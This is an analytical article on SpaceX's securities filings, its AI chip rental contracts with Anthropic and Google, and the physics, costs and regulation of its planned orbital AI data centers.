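The SEC's first letter, with 56 comments, arrived between the two drafts. After the letters came out on July 13, McKenna and Usvyatsky traced changes to SEC comments in five areas: monthly user numbers, risk factors, shareholders' rights, tax, and the number of years over which SpaceX spreads the cost of its equipment. Apart from the risk factors, the changes in the table fall outside those areas. SpaceX's lawyers or bankers may have made them without prompting from the SEC.

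SpaceX described its user numbers more precisely after questions from the SEC. According to McKenna and Usvyatsky, the staff repeatedly asked why the company did not present monthly active users among its key measures. The first draft said that Grok and X "supported over one billion accounts". The second gave 1.3 billion accounts active in the previous twelve months, and added a definition under which the total may include fake, spam and bot accounts. About 550 million were active in a month. The SEC and SpaceX also discussed whether the company should report its AI business in more detail, which matters because the segment combines computing, Grok and a social network. The number of comments was high but not unheard of for a complicated company. McKenna and Usvyatsky note that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase received 55 in its first letter and Alibaba 86.

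SpaceX did not revise its largest claims. Every component of its market estimate is the same in both drafts, and the public version gives the same total. Both drafts describe constellations of "potentially millions of satellites", and *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) reports that the May prospectus also describes data centers "composed of millions of satellites". SpaceX had asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites, so launching millions would require at least one more license, as well as the rockets to carry them.

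Both drafts also call SpaceX "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale." By the week of the listing, the offering documents contained another version, which called SpaceX the only company with "a commercially viable path" to it. That claim is stronger in one respect, because it implies that orbital AI compute will pay for itself as well as that SpaceX can build it.

In the summaries of its confidential drafts, SpaceX said when it expected to launch its next Starlink satellites but gave no start date for AI satellites. The news site SpaceWar, in a skeptical article about the public filing, wrote that believers in the company must accept that "100 gigawatts of annual orbital compute capacity begins deployment in 2028". This phrase conflates launching the first satellites with reaching 100 gigawatts a year. SpaceX could launch a few AI satellites in 2028 and still be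 decades from 100 gigawatts a year, and it had told the SEC in May that the timeline for reaching that goal might be impossible to determine.

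## What customers agreed to pay for

When SpaceX went public, it was already renting out AI chips in and near Memphis, but it had no AI satellites in orbit. In May and June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google agreed to pay it a combined $2.17 billion a month. That is about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Both customers compete with SpaceX's Grok, and both can end their contracts at short notice.

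### The Colossus data centers

Colossus occupies a former factory in Memphis. Colossus II is a group of newer data centers in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the complex at roughly 2 million square feet and reported a plan to eventually install 1 million graphics processing units (GPUs) there. SpaceX buys these chips, which do most of the computation in AI, from Nvidia. The company's computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

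xAI avoided a long wait for grid connections by installing natural gas turbines beside its buildings. Environmental groups objected that it ran many of the early ones without air permits. The sites also have very large Tesla batteries, which smooth out the swings in power use when tens of thousands of chips start or stop together.

SpaceX compares its building times, 122 days for Colossus and 91 for Colossus II, with a benchmark of about two years. This makes the company look somewhat faster than it was, because the benchmark is for a complete data center built on empty land. SpaceX stopped counting when the first group of chips was running, and at Colossus it started with the shell of a factory. Even so, few companies have added capacity this fast.

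The cost comparison in the first draft, $2.7 million per megawatt against about $12.3 million, covers construction of the building and its power and cooling systems but excludes the chips, which are by far the most expensive part of an AI data center. The result also depends on what a company counts as construction. Rented power equipment, for example, could be counted as an operating cost instead.

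SpaceX's capital spending gives a rough idea of the full cost. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026), a newsletter series on the company's filings, noted that the AI segment spent about $20 billion from the start of 2025 to March 2026, when it had about a gigawatt of capacity. That is $20 million per megawatt, seven times the figure in the draft. It may still be too low, because it leaves out spending before 2025 and perhaps some of the equipment that xAI leases from Valor, or too high, because some of the money paid for capacity that was not yet running. Industry estimates from 2025 for a complete AI data center, including chips, were mostly between $35 million and $60 million per megawatt.

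### What Anthropic and Google signed

Anthropic signed on May 3 and Google on June 5, a week before SpaceX's shares began trading.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| End of term | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Reduced fee while capacity builds up | May and June 2026 | Until the end of September 2026 |
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
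| Total at the full fee | About $44 billion | About $30 billion |
| Either side can give 90 days' notice | After the first three months | After December 31, 2026 |

Some reports give Anthropic 220,000 chips instead of 325,000 because they count only the original site, Colossus. The Free Press Journal reported that Colossus has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and would provide Anthropic with 300 megawatts. On May 20, Anthropic said it was expanding into Colossus II, where it would use newer chips. SpaceX gave the total for both sites as approximately 325,000 in its June 3 amendment, so the second site accounts for about 105,000.

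SpaceX also changed its account of how Anthropic could end the agreement. In the passage of the May prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, either party could terminate on 90 days' notice, with no mention of a minimum period. In the June amendment, SpaceX added that this right begins only after an initial three months, which roughly doubles the minimum time Anthropic must pay.

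Google's contract required SpaceX to deliver the chips by September 30. If SpaceX was more than a month late, Google could "immediately terminate the agreement" or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee, Virginia Business reported. Google described the deal as bridge capacity to meet rising demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. Bridge capacity is used until something more permanent is ready, and Google builds its own data centers and AI chips.

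Google is also not an entirely independent customer. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that Google owns SpaceX shares and that one of its executives, Donald Harrison, has sat on SpaceX's board since 2015. A large contract announced a week before the listing could raise the value of those shares. There is no sign that Google bought chips it did not need, but the price Google agreed to is weaker evidence of what an outsider would pay than Anthropic's price.

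### The price of a chip for an hour

Companies usually quote the rent for AI chips per GPU per hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the full fees work out as follows:

- Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) = about $5.27 per GPU-hour
- Google: $920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = about $11.46 per GPU-hour

Google therefore pays more than twice as much per chip, most likely because the chips differ. Colossus contains many H100s, an Nvidia model introduced in 2022 that rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in late 2025. If Anthropic pays $3 an hour for each of the 220,000 chips there, those chips would account for $482 million of its monthly fee. The remaining $768 million would be about $10 an hour for each of the 105,000 newer chips at Colossus II. If Google is getting the newer kind, the two customers may be paying similar prices for similar hardware.

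This split is only an illustration, because SpaceX has not published separate prices for the two sites. Other differences probably matter too. The fees also cover ordinary processors, memory and networking, and the proportions may vary. Google signed a month later, and SpaceX may have had to build new capacity for it.

Both prices look high compared with rates in late 2025. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit-rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium because customers need the computing power immediately and a large data center can take years to build.

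High rents help SpaceX recover the cost of its equipment sooner, though not as quickly as one widely read analysis suggested. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, which presents research by its subsidiary PitchBook, concluded from the $2.7 million figure that SpaceX would recoup its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. But it also said payback would take 2.2 months at double the cost, which implies 1.1 months at the original cost. A larger problem is that the $2.7 million does not cover chips. Anthropic's share of the sites probably uses about 500 megawatts, with 300 at Colossus and around 200 for the newer chips, which use about 2 kilowatts each.

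| Cost included | Per megawatt | For 500 megawatts | Months of Anthropic's full fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction only (first draft) | $2.7 million | $1.35 billion | 1.1 |
| AI capital spending, January 2025 to March 2026 | $20 million | $10 billion | 8 |
| Industry estimates with chips | $35 million to $60 million | $17.5 billion to $30 billion | 14 to 24 |

These payback periods exclude the cost of electricity, staff and borrowing, so the real ones are longer. Recovering the cost of a data center in one or two years would still be excellent, but it would require Anthropic to remain a customer for most of that time.

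### How much the customers must pay

The two contracts are worth about $75 billion over their full terms. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the customers had firmly committed to at most $9 billion of that. For Google, it counted about six months of fees, or $5.5 billion, from October until a notice given at the start of January would take effect. For Anthropic, it counted only the fees for the 90-day notice period, or $3.8 billion.

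That estimate for Anthropic follows the wording of the May prospectus. Under the June wording, Anthropic must stay for three months and then give 90 days' notice, so its commitment is also six months, worth at most $7.5 billion. This raises the firm total to about $13 billion, or 17 percent of the headline value. The actual total is somewhat lower because SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced, undisclosed fee for the first two months.

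SpaceX's accounts point to a similar amount. After the second quarter, SiliconANGLE reported that the cloud contracts signed that quarter included $14.1 billion in contracted sales. Accounting rules generally exclude from this figure any later months that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, which would explain why it is so far below $75 billion.

Musk wrote on May 28 that the short notice period "was our request, not Anthropic's", and that SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became very scarce. This is plausible, since a company that expects to train larger models would not want to give up half its capacity for three years. But both sides can use the clause. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that customers could leave if cheaper capacity became available.

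As of late November, neither customer appeared to be preparing to leave. Musk said that Google wanted more compute (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*), although Google would soon have the right to give notice. From January 2027, both contracts will work much like subscriptions, with about three months of income guaranteed at any time.

### Later customers

SpaceX signed a third large customer soon after listing. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops AI models, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in all. The contract makes SpaceX a little less dependent on its other two large customers, though the monthly fee is only 7 percent of what those two pay together. Constantin also noted that Nvidia has invested in Reflection, which rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Some of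 the demand may therefore depend on Nvidia's own money.

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was in talks on a deal, potentially worth billions of dollars, to provide the Pentagon with data center capacity for running AI models. A government customer would be valuable because it would be less likely than Google or Anthropic to replace SpaceX's data centers with its own, but talks are much weaker evidence than a signed contract.

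### The purchase of Cursor

Cursor, an AI coding tool maker formally named Anysphere, began as both a customer and a possible acquisition. In April 2026, it agreed to use SpaceX's chips and work with SpaceX to improve models, including Grok, and SpaceX received an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares.

If SpaceX declined its option to buy Cursor, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for "deferred services". After the public offering, it would have to pay this $10 billion in cash, using more than a tenth of the money it had just raised. Buying Cursor required only new shares, which would slightly reduce existing shareholders' part of the company. At the offering price of $135, the $60 billion purchase would take about 444 million shares, or 3.4 percent of those in existence. The final number depended on the average share price over the seven trading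 days before closing.

SpaceX agreed to the purchase during the second quarter and completed it in the third. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, listed Cursor among the reasons for the quarter's jump in AI revenue.

In its June filing, SpaceX gave two main reasons for buying Cursor. Programmers' work would provide useful training data, because people can check whether code runs, and SpaceX could put its models in software that programmers already use. The purchase also gave SpaceX another use for its chips. SpaceX can keep selling coding tools to outside customers if Anthropic and Google leave, but Cursor's computing on those chips is now an internal cost and no longer evidence of outside demand.

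### Is SpaceX a neocloud?

After SpaceX's first quarterly report as a public company, The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* called it a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The label matters to investors because they usually pay much less for a dollar of rental income than for a dollar earned from software that nobody else can sell.

Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against Enron before its collapse, argued that SpaceX's chip rental is a commodity business that deserves a low multiple, meaning that it should be valued at a small number of times its yearly revenue or profit. He also argued that the rental contracts suggest xAI's own models do not need the capacity.

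Even at ten times revenue, a generous multiple for a commodity business, $26 billion a year of rent would be worth $260 billion. That is about 15 percent of the $1.77 trillion valuation at which SpaceX sold its shares. The contracts can support a valuable business, but something else has to justify most of the price.

Good evidence supports the commodity view. SpaceX rents out Nvidia chips that other companies can also buy, and new suppliers are appearing. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a Reuters report that Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years. SpaceX's contracts are also less secure than those of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, which earns most of its revenue from multi-year contracts that customers must pay whether or not they use the chips.

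Today's prices suggest otherwise, but they reflect a shortage that could end. SpaceX's more lasting advantage would be building quickly and cheaply, because the lowest-cost producer in a commodity business can profit when others cannot. If the $2.7 million figure is right, SpaceX saves $9.6 million per megawatt on construction, or about 16 to 27 percent of the full cost of $35 million to $60 million. That advantage would be real but far smaller than the fourfold one PitchBook described, since every company has to pay Nvidia for the chips.

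Chanos's point about Grok is harder to settle. By the estimates above, the chips promised to Anthropic and Google need about 700 megawatts, or half of SpaceX's capacity in June. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for its own models too and was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. It described renting and developing AI as a "dual monetization strategy" and kept the right to take the chips back. But it also wrote that physical infrastructure, more than models, would decide which AI companies win, and if that is true, it is renting the decisive advantage to its rivals.

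Technical problems may partly explain the rental. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus to its other data centers. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so slow links or older chips hold up the rest. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among separate machines. If the report is right, SpaceX may have needed more capacity for Grok but been unable to use this site well. That would fit poorly with its claim to be the only company with such tight control over its infrastructure.

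By November the chips were apparently in demand inside the company too. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk had warned engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs, and had suggested that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. That suggests a somewhat different problem from the one Chanos described. SpaceX could use the chips for its own projects, but it might earn less that way than by renting them to Anthropic and Google.

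SpaceX's supporters reply that the rental business does not depend on Grok. PitchBook argued that Anthropic's contract proves the data centers are valuable on their own, and that Anthropic would be the last company to rent them if Grok were SpaceX's main advantage. Cray likewise said that AI revenue "doesn't strictly have to come from Grok". This is a good defense of the data centers, but those who make it concede much of Chanos's argument. The defense also does little to support the prospectus's market estimate, which consists mostly of AI software for businesses.

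### Demand for computing on Earth

The contracts are strong evidence that AI developers want more computing power than they can quickly build. Anthropic had no stake in SpaceX's success, yet it agreed to pay SpaceX, a direct competitor, $15 billion a year. SpaceX had already earned $1.6 billion from its cloud contracts by the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE.

The Anthropic and Google contracts support SpaceX's claim that compute is scarce, but they provide little evidence for the other steps in its argument for orbital data centers. Both customers are renting chips that SpaceX installed on the ground within months, and they have not agreed in these contracts to pay extra for chips in space. High rents could help an orbital data center cover its costs, but they also encourage Meta, OpenAI and others to build more on Earth. SpaceX expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as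 2028", and the two contracts end by June 2029 even if neither customer leaves early.

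## How a data center in orbit would work

The AI satellites that SpaceX hopes to start deploying in 2028 would each have about as much computing power as one rack of chips on the ground. SpaceX showed its first design, AI1, in a video on June 8, 2026, four days before its shares began trading. AI1 would use an average of 120 kilowatts for computing, with a peak of 150 kilowatts, and would span 70 meters (Quartz, 2026), slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747. An Nvidia rack from 2025 with 72 GPUs uses about the same power. At 72 chips per satellite, SpaceX would need about 1,500 satellites to match the 110,000 chips in its contract with Google.

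The full plan is for a million satellites. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts their combined power at 120 gigawatts, enough for tens of millions of GPUs and potentially 100 million. With 100 million, each GPU would get only 1.2 kilowatts. Newer chips on the ground use about 2 kilowatts each, including their supporting equipment, and at that rate 120 gigawatts would power about 60 million.

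### From sunlight to an answer

The design starts with the orbit. Most satellites in low orbit pass through Earth's shadow about 15 times a day, but a satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of these passes. This orbit runs nearly over the poles, and the pull of Earth's equatorial bulge turns its plane once a year, which keeps the plane at the same angle to the Sun. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, so the Sun is always off to one side. Google studied this orbit for Project Suncatcher, its own plan for AI satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* that a solar panel there can receive up to eight times as much energy per year as one at middle latitudes on the ground. SpaceX gives a more cautious figure of "more than five times."

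A dawn-dusk satellite at around 600 kilometers gets nearly constant sunlight, but for some weeks around one solstice it spends up to 20 minutes of each orbit in shadow. According to the FCC, SpaceX also plans satellites in an orbit tilted 30 degrees to the equator. Those would enter Earth's shadow on almost every orbit, often for about a third of the time, and would need batteries or have to stop computing while in shadow. Musk's claim in January that solar power in space needs no batteries is nearly true of the dawn-dusk satellites but wrong for the others.

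AI1's solar panels produce up to 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, which implies an area of about 600 square meters. The chips turn almost all of that electricity into heat. Pumps move a liquid past the chips and out to large radiators, which release the heat into space as infrared light.

Lasers connect the satellites to one another and to Starlink, and Starlink carries the data to and from the ground by radio. A question typed into Grok might go up to a Starlink satellite, across by laser to an AI satellite with idle chips, and back the same way. The extra distance would add perhaps tens of milliseconds to an answer that takes seconds. Starlink gives SpaceX an advantage, because any other company would first have to build or rent such a network. Google's team lists fast optical links to the ground among its unsolved problems. The best demonstration they cite, by NASA in 2023,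 reached 200 gigabits per second.

Musk has made the satellite sound easy to build, describing an AI satellite in remarks quoted by the Miami Herald as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and laser links. Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, called AI1 simpler than a Starlink satellite because it does not need the same large antennas, TechSpot reported. Leaving out those antennas does simplify the design, but Google's team estimates that a current Starlink satellite, the v2 mini, has about 28 kilowatts of solar power, so AI1 would have to handle more than five times as much electricity and heat.

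The design has probably changed since June. *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (Basenor, 2026), a retailer's blog post, shows a July message in which Musk confirmed an increase to 250 kilowatts at peak. Supplying that much power with the June panels would take about 1,000 square meters of them, unless batteries supplied the peaks. The satellite has not grown much, if at all. In November, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gave its size as 70 to 75 meters.

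### Panels and radiators for 100 kilowatts of chips

Two short calculations show how large such a satellite has to be. Suppose its chips use 100 kilowatts. Google's team assumes that solar cells turn 22 percent of the sunlight in orbit (1,361 watts per square meter) into electricity and cover 90 percent of the panel:

1,361 × 0.22 × 0.90 = about 270 watts per square meter

The satellite would therefore need about 370 square meters of panels, or 400 at AI1's stated 250 watts per square meter. It would need more to power pumps and lasers and to make up for solar cells weakening with age. AI1 has a quarter more solar power than its average computing load, and the same margin would bring this satellite's panels to 500 square meters, roughly the area of two tennis courts.

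The area of the radiator follows from the law for heat given off by a warm surface:

P = εσAT⁴

- P is the heat given off, in watts. Here it is 100,000, because nearly all the electricity becomes heat.
- ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. A good coating reaches about 0.9.
- σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
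- A is the radiating area in square meters.
- T is the temperature of the surface in kelvins, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.

A flat radiator gives off heat from both faces, so it needs only half of A.

| Radiator temperature | Heat per square meter of surface | Surface needed (A) | Size of a two-sided radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27°C (300 K) | 413 watts | 242 m² | 121 m² |
| 57°C (330 K) | 605 watts | 165 m² | 83 m² |
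| 77°C (350 K) | 766 watts | 131 m² | 65 m² |

A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the heat each square meter radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it, and chips fail sooner when they run hot.

The radiator also absorbs infrared heat from Earth. Standing upright in low orbit, it takes in roughly 50 watts per square meter on each face, which raises the size needed at 57°C from 83 to about 91 square meters. In direct sunlight, even a white surface that absorbs only a fifth of the light would gain about 270 watts per square meter, so the radiator has to stay edge-on to the Sun. That is fairly easy in a dawn-dusk orbit, where the Sun's direction changes slowly.

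Based on these figures, a satellite could probably radiate away its heat in a vacuum, despite the common objection that the heat has nowhere to go. The radiator is large, but much smaller than the solar panels the satellite needs anyway.

### Getting the heat out of the chips

The formula assumes that the whole radiator is at one temperature, and achieving that is the harder part. A modern AI chip produces about a thousand watts of heat in a few square centimeters of silicon, and the cooling system has to spread it over many square meters of radiator.

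A practical radiator can remove much less heat than the formula gives. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, a 2025 design study, describes a system in which water circulates past the processors and then through thin aluminum tubes with graphite fins. The radiator measures about 2 by 3 meters, weighs about 5 kilograms and removes 2 kilowatts while keeping the electronics at about 80°C. That is 333 watts per square meter, about a fifth of what the formula gives for a radiator at a uniform 80°C that radiates from both faces. At the same rate, removing 100 kilowatts would take 300 square meters. The design is preliminary and SpaceX may do much better, but a realistic radiator could be several times the size in the table.

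AI1's cooling system relies on pumps, with spare loops in case one fails and shielding against micrometeoroids. According to TechSpot, the coolant is more likely to be ammonia than water. The International Space Station has used pumped ammonia for years in a system that can remove about 70 kilowatts of heat, so the method has been proven at more than half of AI1's average load. Pumps on the station have failed, and astronauts went outside to replace them in 2010 and 2013, whereas AI1 would have only its spares. Because pumps can fail, Google's team would prefer a cooling system without moving parts, but it has not yet demonstrated one at full scale.

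*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes another way around the problem, which is to sandwich the chips between the solar cells and a radiator of the same area. Heat then travels only a short distance, and the satellite needs no separate radiator. The chips add nothing to the total heat, since they use energy the panel has already absorbed from the Sun. By the formula above, a dark panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58°C, which chips can tolerate.

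The drawback of this design is that it spreads the chips over a huge area. Conventional designs pack them tightly so that they can exchange data quickly and with little power. The proposed 16-megawatt satellite would need more than 50,000 square meters of panels. Google's team also expects designs to become more integrated eventually, but has started with separate parts.

### Radiation

Charged particles slowly degrade the material in chips, and a single particle can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1. The Google study has some of the best evidence on both effects. Researchers ran test programs while a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI chips, was in a proton beam with its server.

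The gradual damage from radiation turned out to be manageable. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, a chip would absorb an estimated 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. In testing, the chip's most sensitive part, its memory, began to malfunction at 2,000 rad. No chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rad.

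Bit flips are more troublesome. The chip made an undetected error about once per 17 rad of radiation, or nine times a year in orbit. If it answers one request per second, about one answer in 3 million would be affected. The researchers considered this probably acceptable for inference, which is using a finished model to answer questions, but said the effect on training needed more study.

Errors are a bigger problem for training than for answering queries, which is why the two are treated separately. A satellite with 72 such chips would make one or two silent errors a day, each affecting a single answer. A training run on 100,000 chips would have about 100 an hour, and a wrong number in training can pass into the model. Those 100,000 chips would also have about 40 memory errors an hour that the hardware detects but cannot correct. In the tests, every error of this kind stopped the program.

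The beam test covered only one type of chip, not the Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX uses today, and it used protons, which do not reproduce the heavier particles in cosmic rays. Google's example flies at 650 kilometers, but SpaceX has permission to go up to about 1,000, where the radiation dose is considerably higher.

Tests in space have been small so far. In November 2025, Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, ran a Google language model on it and trained a tiny model on the works of Shakespeare. This was good evidence that a data center GPU can work in orbit, but one H100 uses less than 1 percent of AI1's power. Hewlett Packard Enterprise kept ordinary servers running on the space station from 2017 to 2019, although several of their storage drives failed. The tether study describes occasional resets and reboots as the usual effect of radiation, and argues that inference can tolerate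 them because another machine can redo a few seconds of work.

### Failures that nobody can repair

AI chips fail fairly often on the ground too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty GPUs or their memory caused just over half. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, and at that rate a satellite would lose more than a third of its chips in five years. The true rate of permanent failure is lower, because restarting or reseating a chip often fixes it. Radiation and launch vibration would raise the rate for chips in orbit.

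When a part fails in a data center on Earth, a technician replaces it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this kind of repair "obviously impracticable in space" and suggest carrying spare chips as the simplest answer. Spares can make up for scattered chip failures, but they can't keep a satellite working if it loses its cooling or its ability to point at the Sun.

AI chips are out of date after about five years, which is also roughly how long a Starlink satellite lasts. SpaceX's supporters can reasonably cite this in defense of putting data centers in orbit. But the owner of a building in Memphis can install new chips and keep the power supply and cooling, while in orbit the panels and radiators burn up with the old chips.

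### Links for training and links for answering questions

Training AI models requires very fast links between chips. In Google's ground clusters, each chip has links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. A Starlink laser link between two satellites carries about 100 gigabits per second in total, and Google's team estimates that an orbital cluster would need links that carry about 10,000 gigabits per second.

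Their solution is to fly the satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so at 5,000 kilometers it is nearly 200 meters wide and the receiver catches only about a millionth of a watt. Standard data center equipment needs hundreds of times more light. At a few hundred kilometers, enough light arrives for one telescope to send 24 colors, each carrying its own data, for a total of 9,600 gigabits per second. At around a kilometer, several beams can run side by side. On a laboratory bench, the team sent 800 gigabits per second each way over a short distance.

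Google modeled a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometer, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Simulations suggest that the satellites would need only modest amounts of fuel to hold formation. But SpaceX's AI1 satellite is 70 meters wide, so two side by side at the closest spacing could have just 30 meters between their tips. SpaceX would need either a looser formation or smaller satellites.

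Inference is much easier to run in orbit than training. A rack of 72 GPUs has enough memory to hold a large language model, so one satellite could answer questions on its own. Sending text also takes very little bandwidth. The design SpaceX has described, with AI satellites connected through Starlink-style lasers, is well suited to inference but poorly suited to training frontier models.

That limits one part of the prospectus's argument, that more compute lets a developer train better models. Orbital inference could still help indirectly, because answering users' questions in orbit would free chips in Memphis for training.

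### The license for one million satellites

SpaceX's application to the FCC, filed on January 30, 2026, left out the satellites' size, exact orbits and cost, according to Scientific American. SpaceX asked for altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, which it called "largely unused". Normally a company must launch half of a constellation within six years and the rest within nine, and must post a bond that it forfeits if it fails to do so. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive both requirements, along with the usual procedure of considering rival applicants for the same radio frequencies together.

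Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the plan, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Unlike the astronomers, Amazon and Viasat had a commercial reason to object, because their satellite internet services compete with Starlink.

The FCC approved the constellation, by then named Starmind, on November 25. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the decision "a historic first" (CBS News, *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*, 2026). The commission found that approval would serve the public interest by letting SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology" (quoted in David, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*, 2026).

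SpaceX did not get everything it had asked for. The license stops at 1,002 kilometers, and the radio frequencies for sending data down cover half the range in the application. On the other hand, Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, reports that the FCC required no bond and no environmental review, and that SpaceX's first deadline is in 2033. Canales expects "a pilot fleet at most", because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of the chips. (Canales once worked for Viasat, and discloses it.)

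The license removes a legal obstacle, but it is little evidence that the satellites would work or make money. The FCC mainly manages radio frequencies and didn't have to decide either question. SpaceX will also have competition for orbits. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications by Starcloud for up to 88,000 satellites and by Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, for 51,600. According to David, the FCC is still reviewing other proposals for orbital data centers.

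### Collisions and debris

About 14,000 working satellites were in orbit at the start of 2026, most of them Starlinks. A million satellites would be about 70 times as many. AI1's solar panels cover nearly six times the area of those on a Starlink v2 mini.

SpaceX is already good at steering its satellites around other objects. Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2025, or roughly 40 a year for each satellite. At that rate, a million satellites would make 40 million a year, more than one every second. This estimate is crude, because careful spacing within each layer of orbits could reduce the number, while more crowded orbits and larger satellites would increase it.

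Satellites that stop responding are a bigger concern, because they can't steer. If 1 percent of the constellation failed this way, it would leave 10,000 uncontrolled objects in orbit, about as many as the whole Starlink network had in early 2026. How long debris stays in orbit depends heavily on altitude. Thin air usually drags it down within years at 500 kilometers, but fragments can stay up for centuries at 1,000 kilometers. The FCC cut off the range above 1,002 kilometers, where debris would last longest, but the upper part of what remains is still risky.

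Even satellites that never fail eventually have to come down. If each lasts five years, SpaceX would have to dispose of 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day. Satellites that burn up leave aluminum oxide high in the atmosphere, and scientists do not yet know how much this harms the ozone layer.

### The night sky

According to *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026), the American Astronomical Society warned on December 2 that the constellation could fundamentally threaten ground-based astronomy and change the natural night sky. Satellites leave bright streaks across telescope images when they reflect sunlight. Most satellites in low orbit go dark for part of the night, when they enter Earth's shadow. SpaceX wants its satellites in constant sunlight, so the ones in dawn-dusk orbits would almost never go dark.

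The number of satellites alone would be a problem for astronomers. If a million satellites were spread evenly around Earth at an altitude of 750 kilometers, about 50,000 would be above the horizon at any place and time. More than 6,000 of those would be at least 30 degrees up, in the part of the sky that telescopes mostly use. Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits would instead crowd along the line between day and night, so the search for asteroids near the Sun, which takes place during twilight, might suffer most.

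The satellites may be fainter than their size suggests. Panels that always face the Sun show only their unlit backs to much of the night side, and a radiator held edge-on to the Sun reflects little light. The satellites in 30-degree orbits would benefit less from this, because an observer after sunset could see the lit faces of those in the eastern sky. SpaceX has dimmed Starlink satellites by adding coatings and tilting their panels, but tilting AI1's panels would reduce its computing power.

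## What orbital data centers would cost and when they could fly

SpaceX's goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital compute a year would take 10,000 Starship launches a year at 100 tons each, or one every 53 minutes. The goal assumes very light satellites, at 10 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and each extra kilogram per kilowatt would add 1,000 launches a year.

### How light a satellite can be

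In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated that a complete satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. Solar panels account for about 17 kilograms, radiators for 12.5, and everything else for 5 to 30. Even with no electrical losses or aging, the panels alone would weigh 13 kilograms per kilowatt, more than SpaceX allows for the whole satellite.

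These figures depend on the hardware Turyshev assumed, and SpaceX could do better. The tether study's radiator, for example, weighs 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt of heat it removes, a fifth of Turyshev's figure. SpaceX's newest satellite, the Starlink V3, is also lighter for its power. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) lists its mass as 2,000 kilograms and its solar power as about 100 kilowatts, or 20 kilograms per kilowatt. With the less efficient solar cells that Google's team assumed, that ratio would be about 30.

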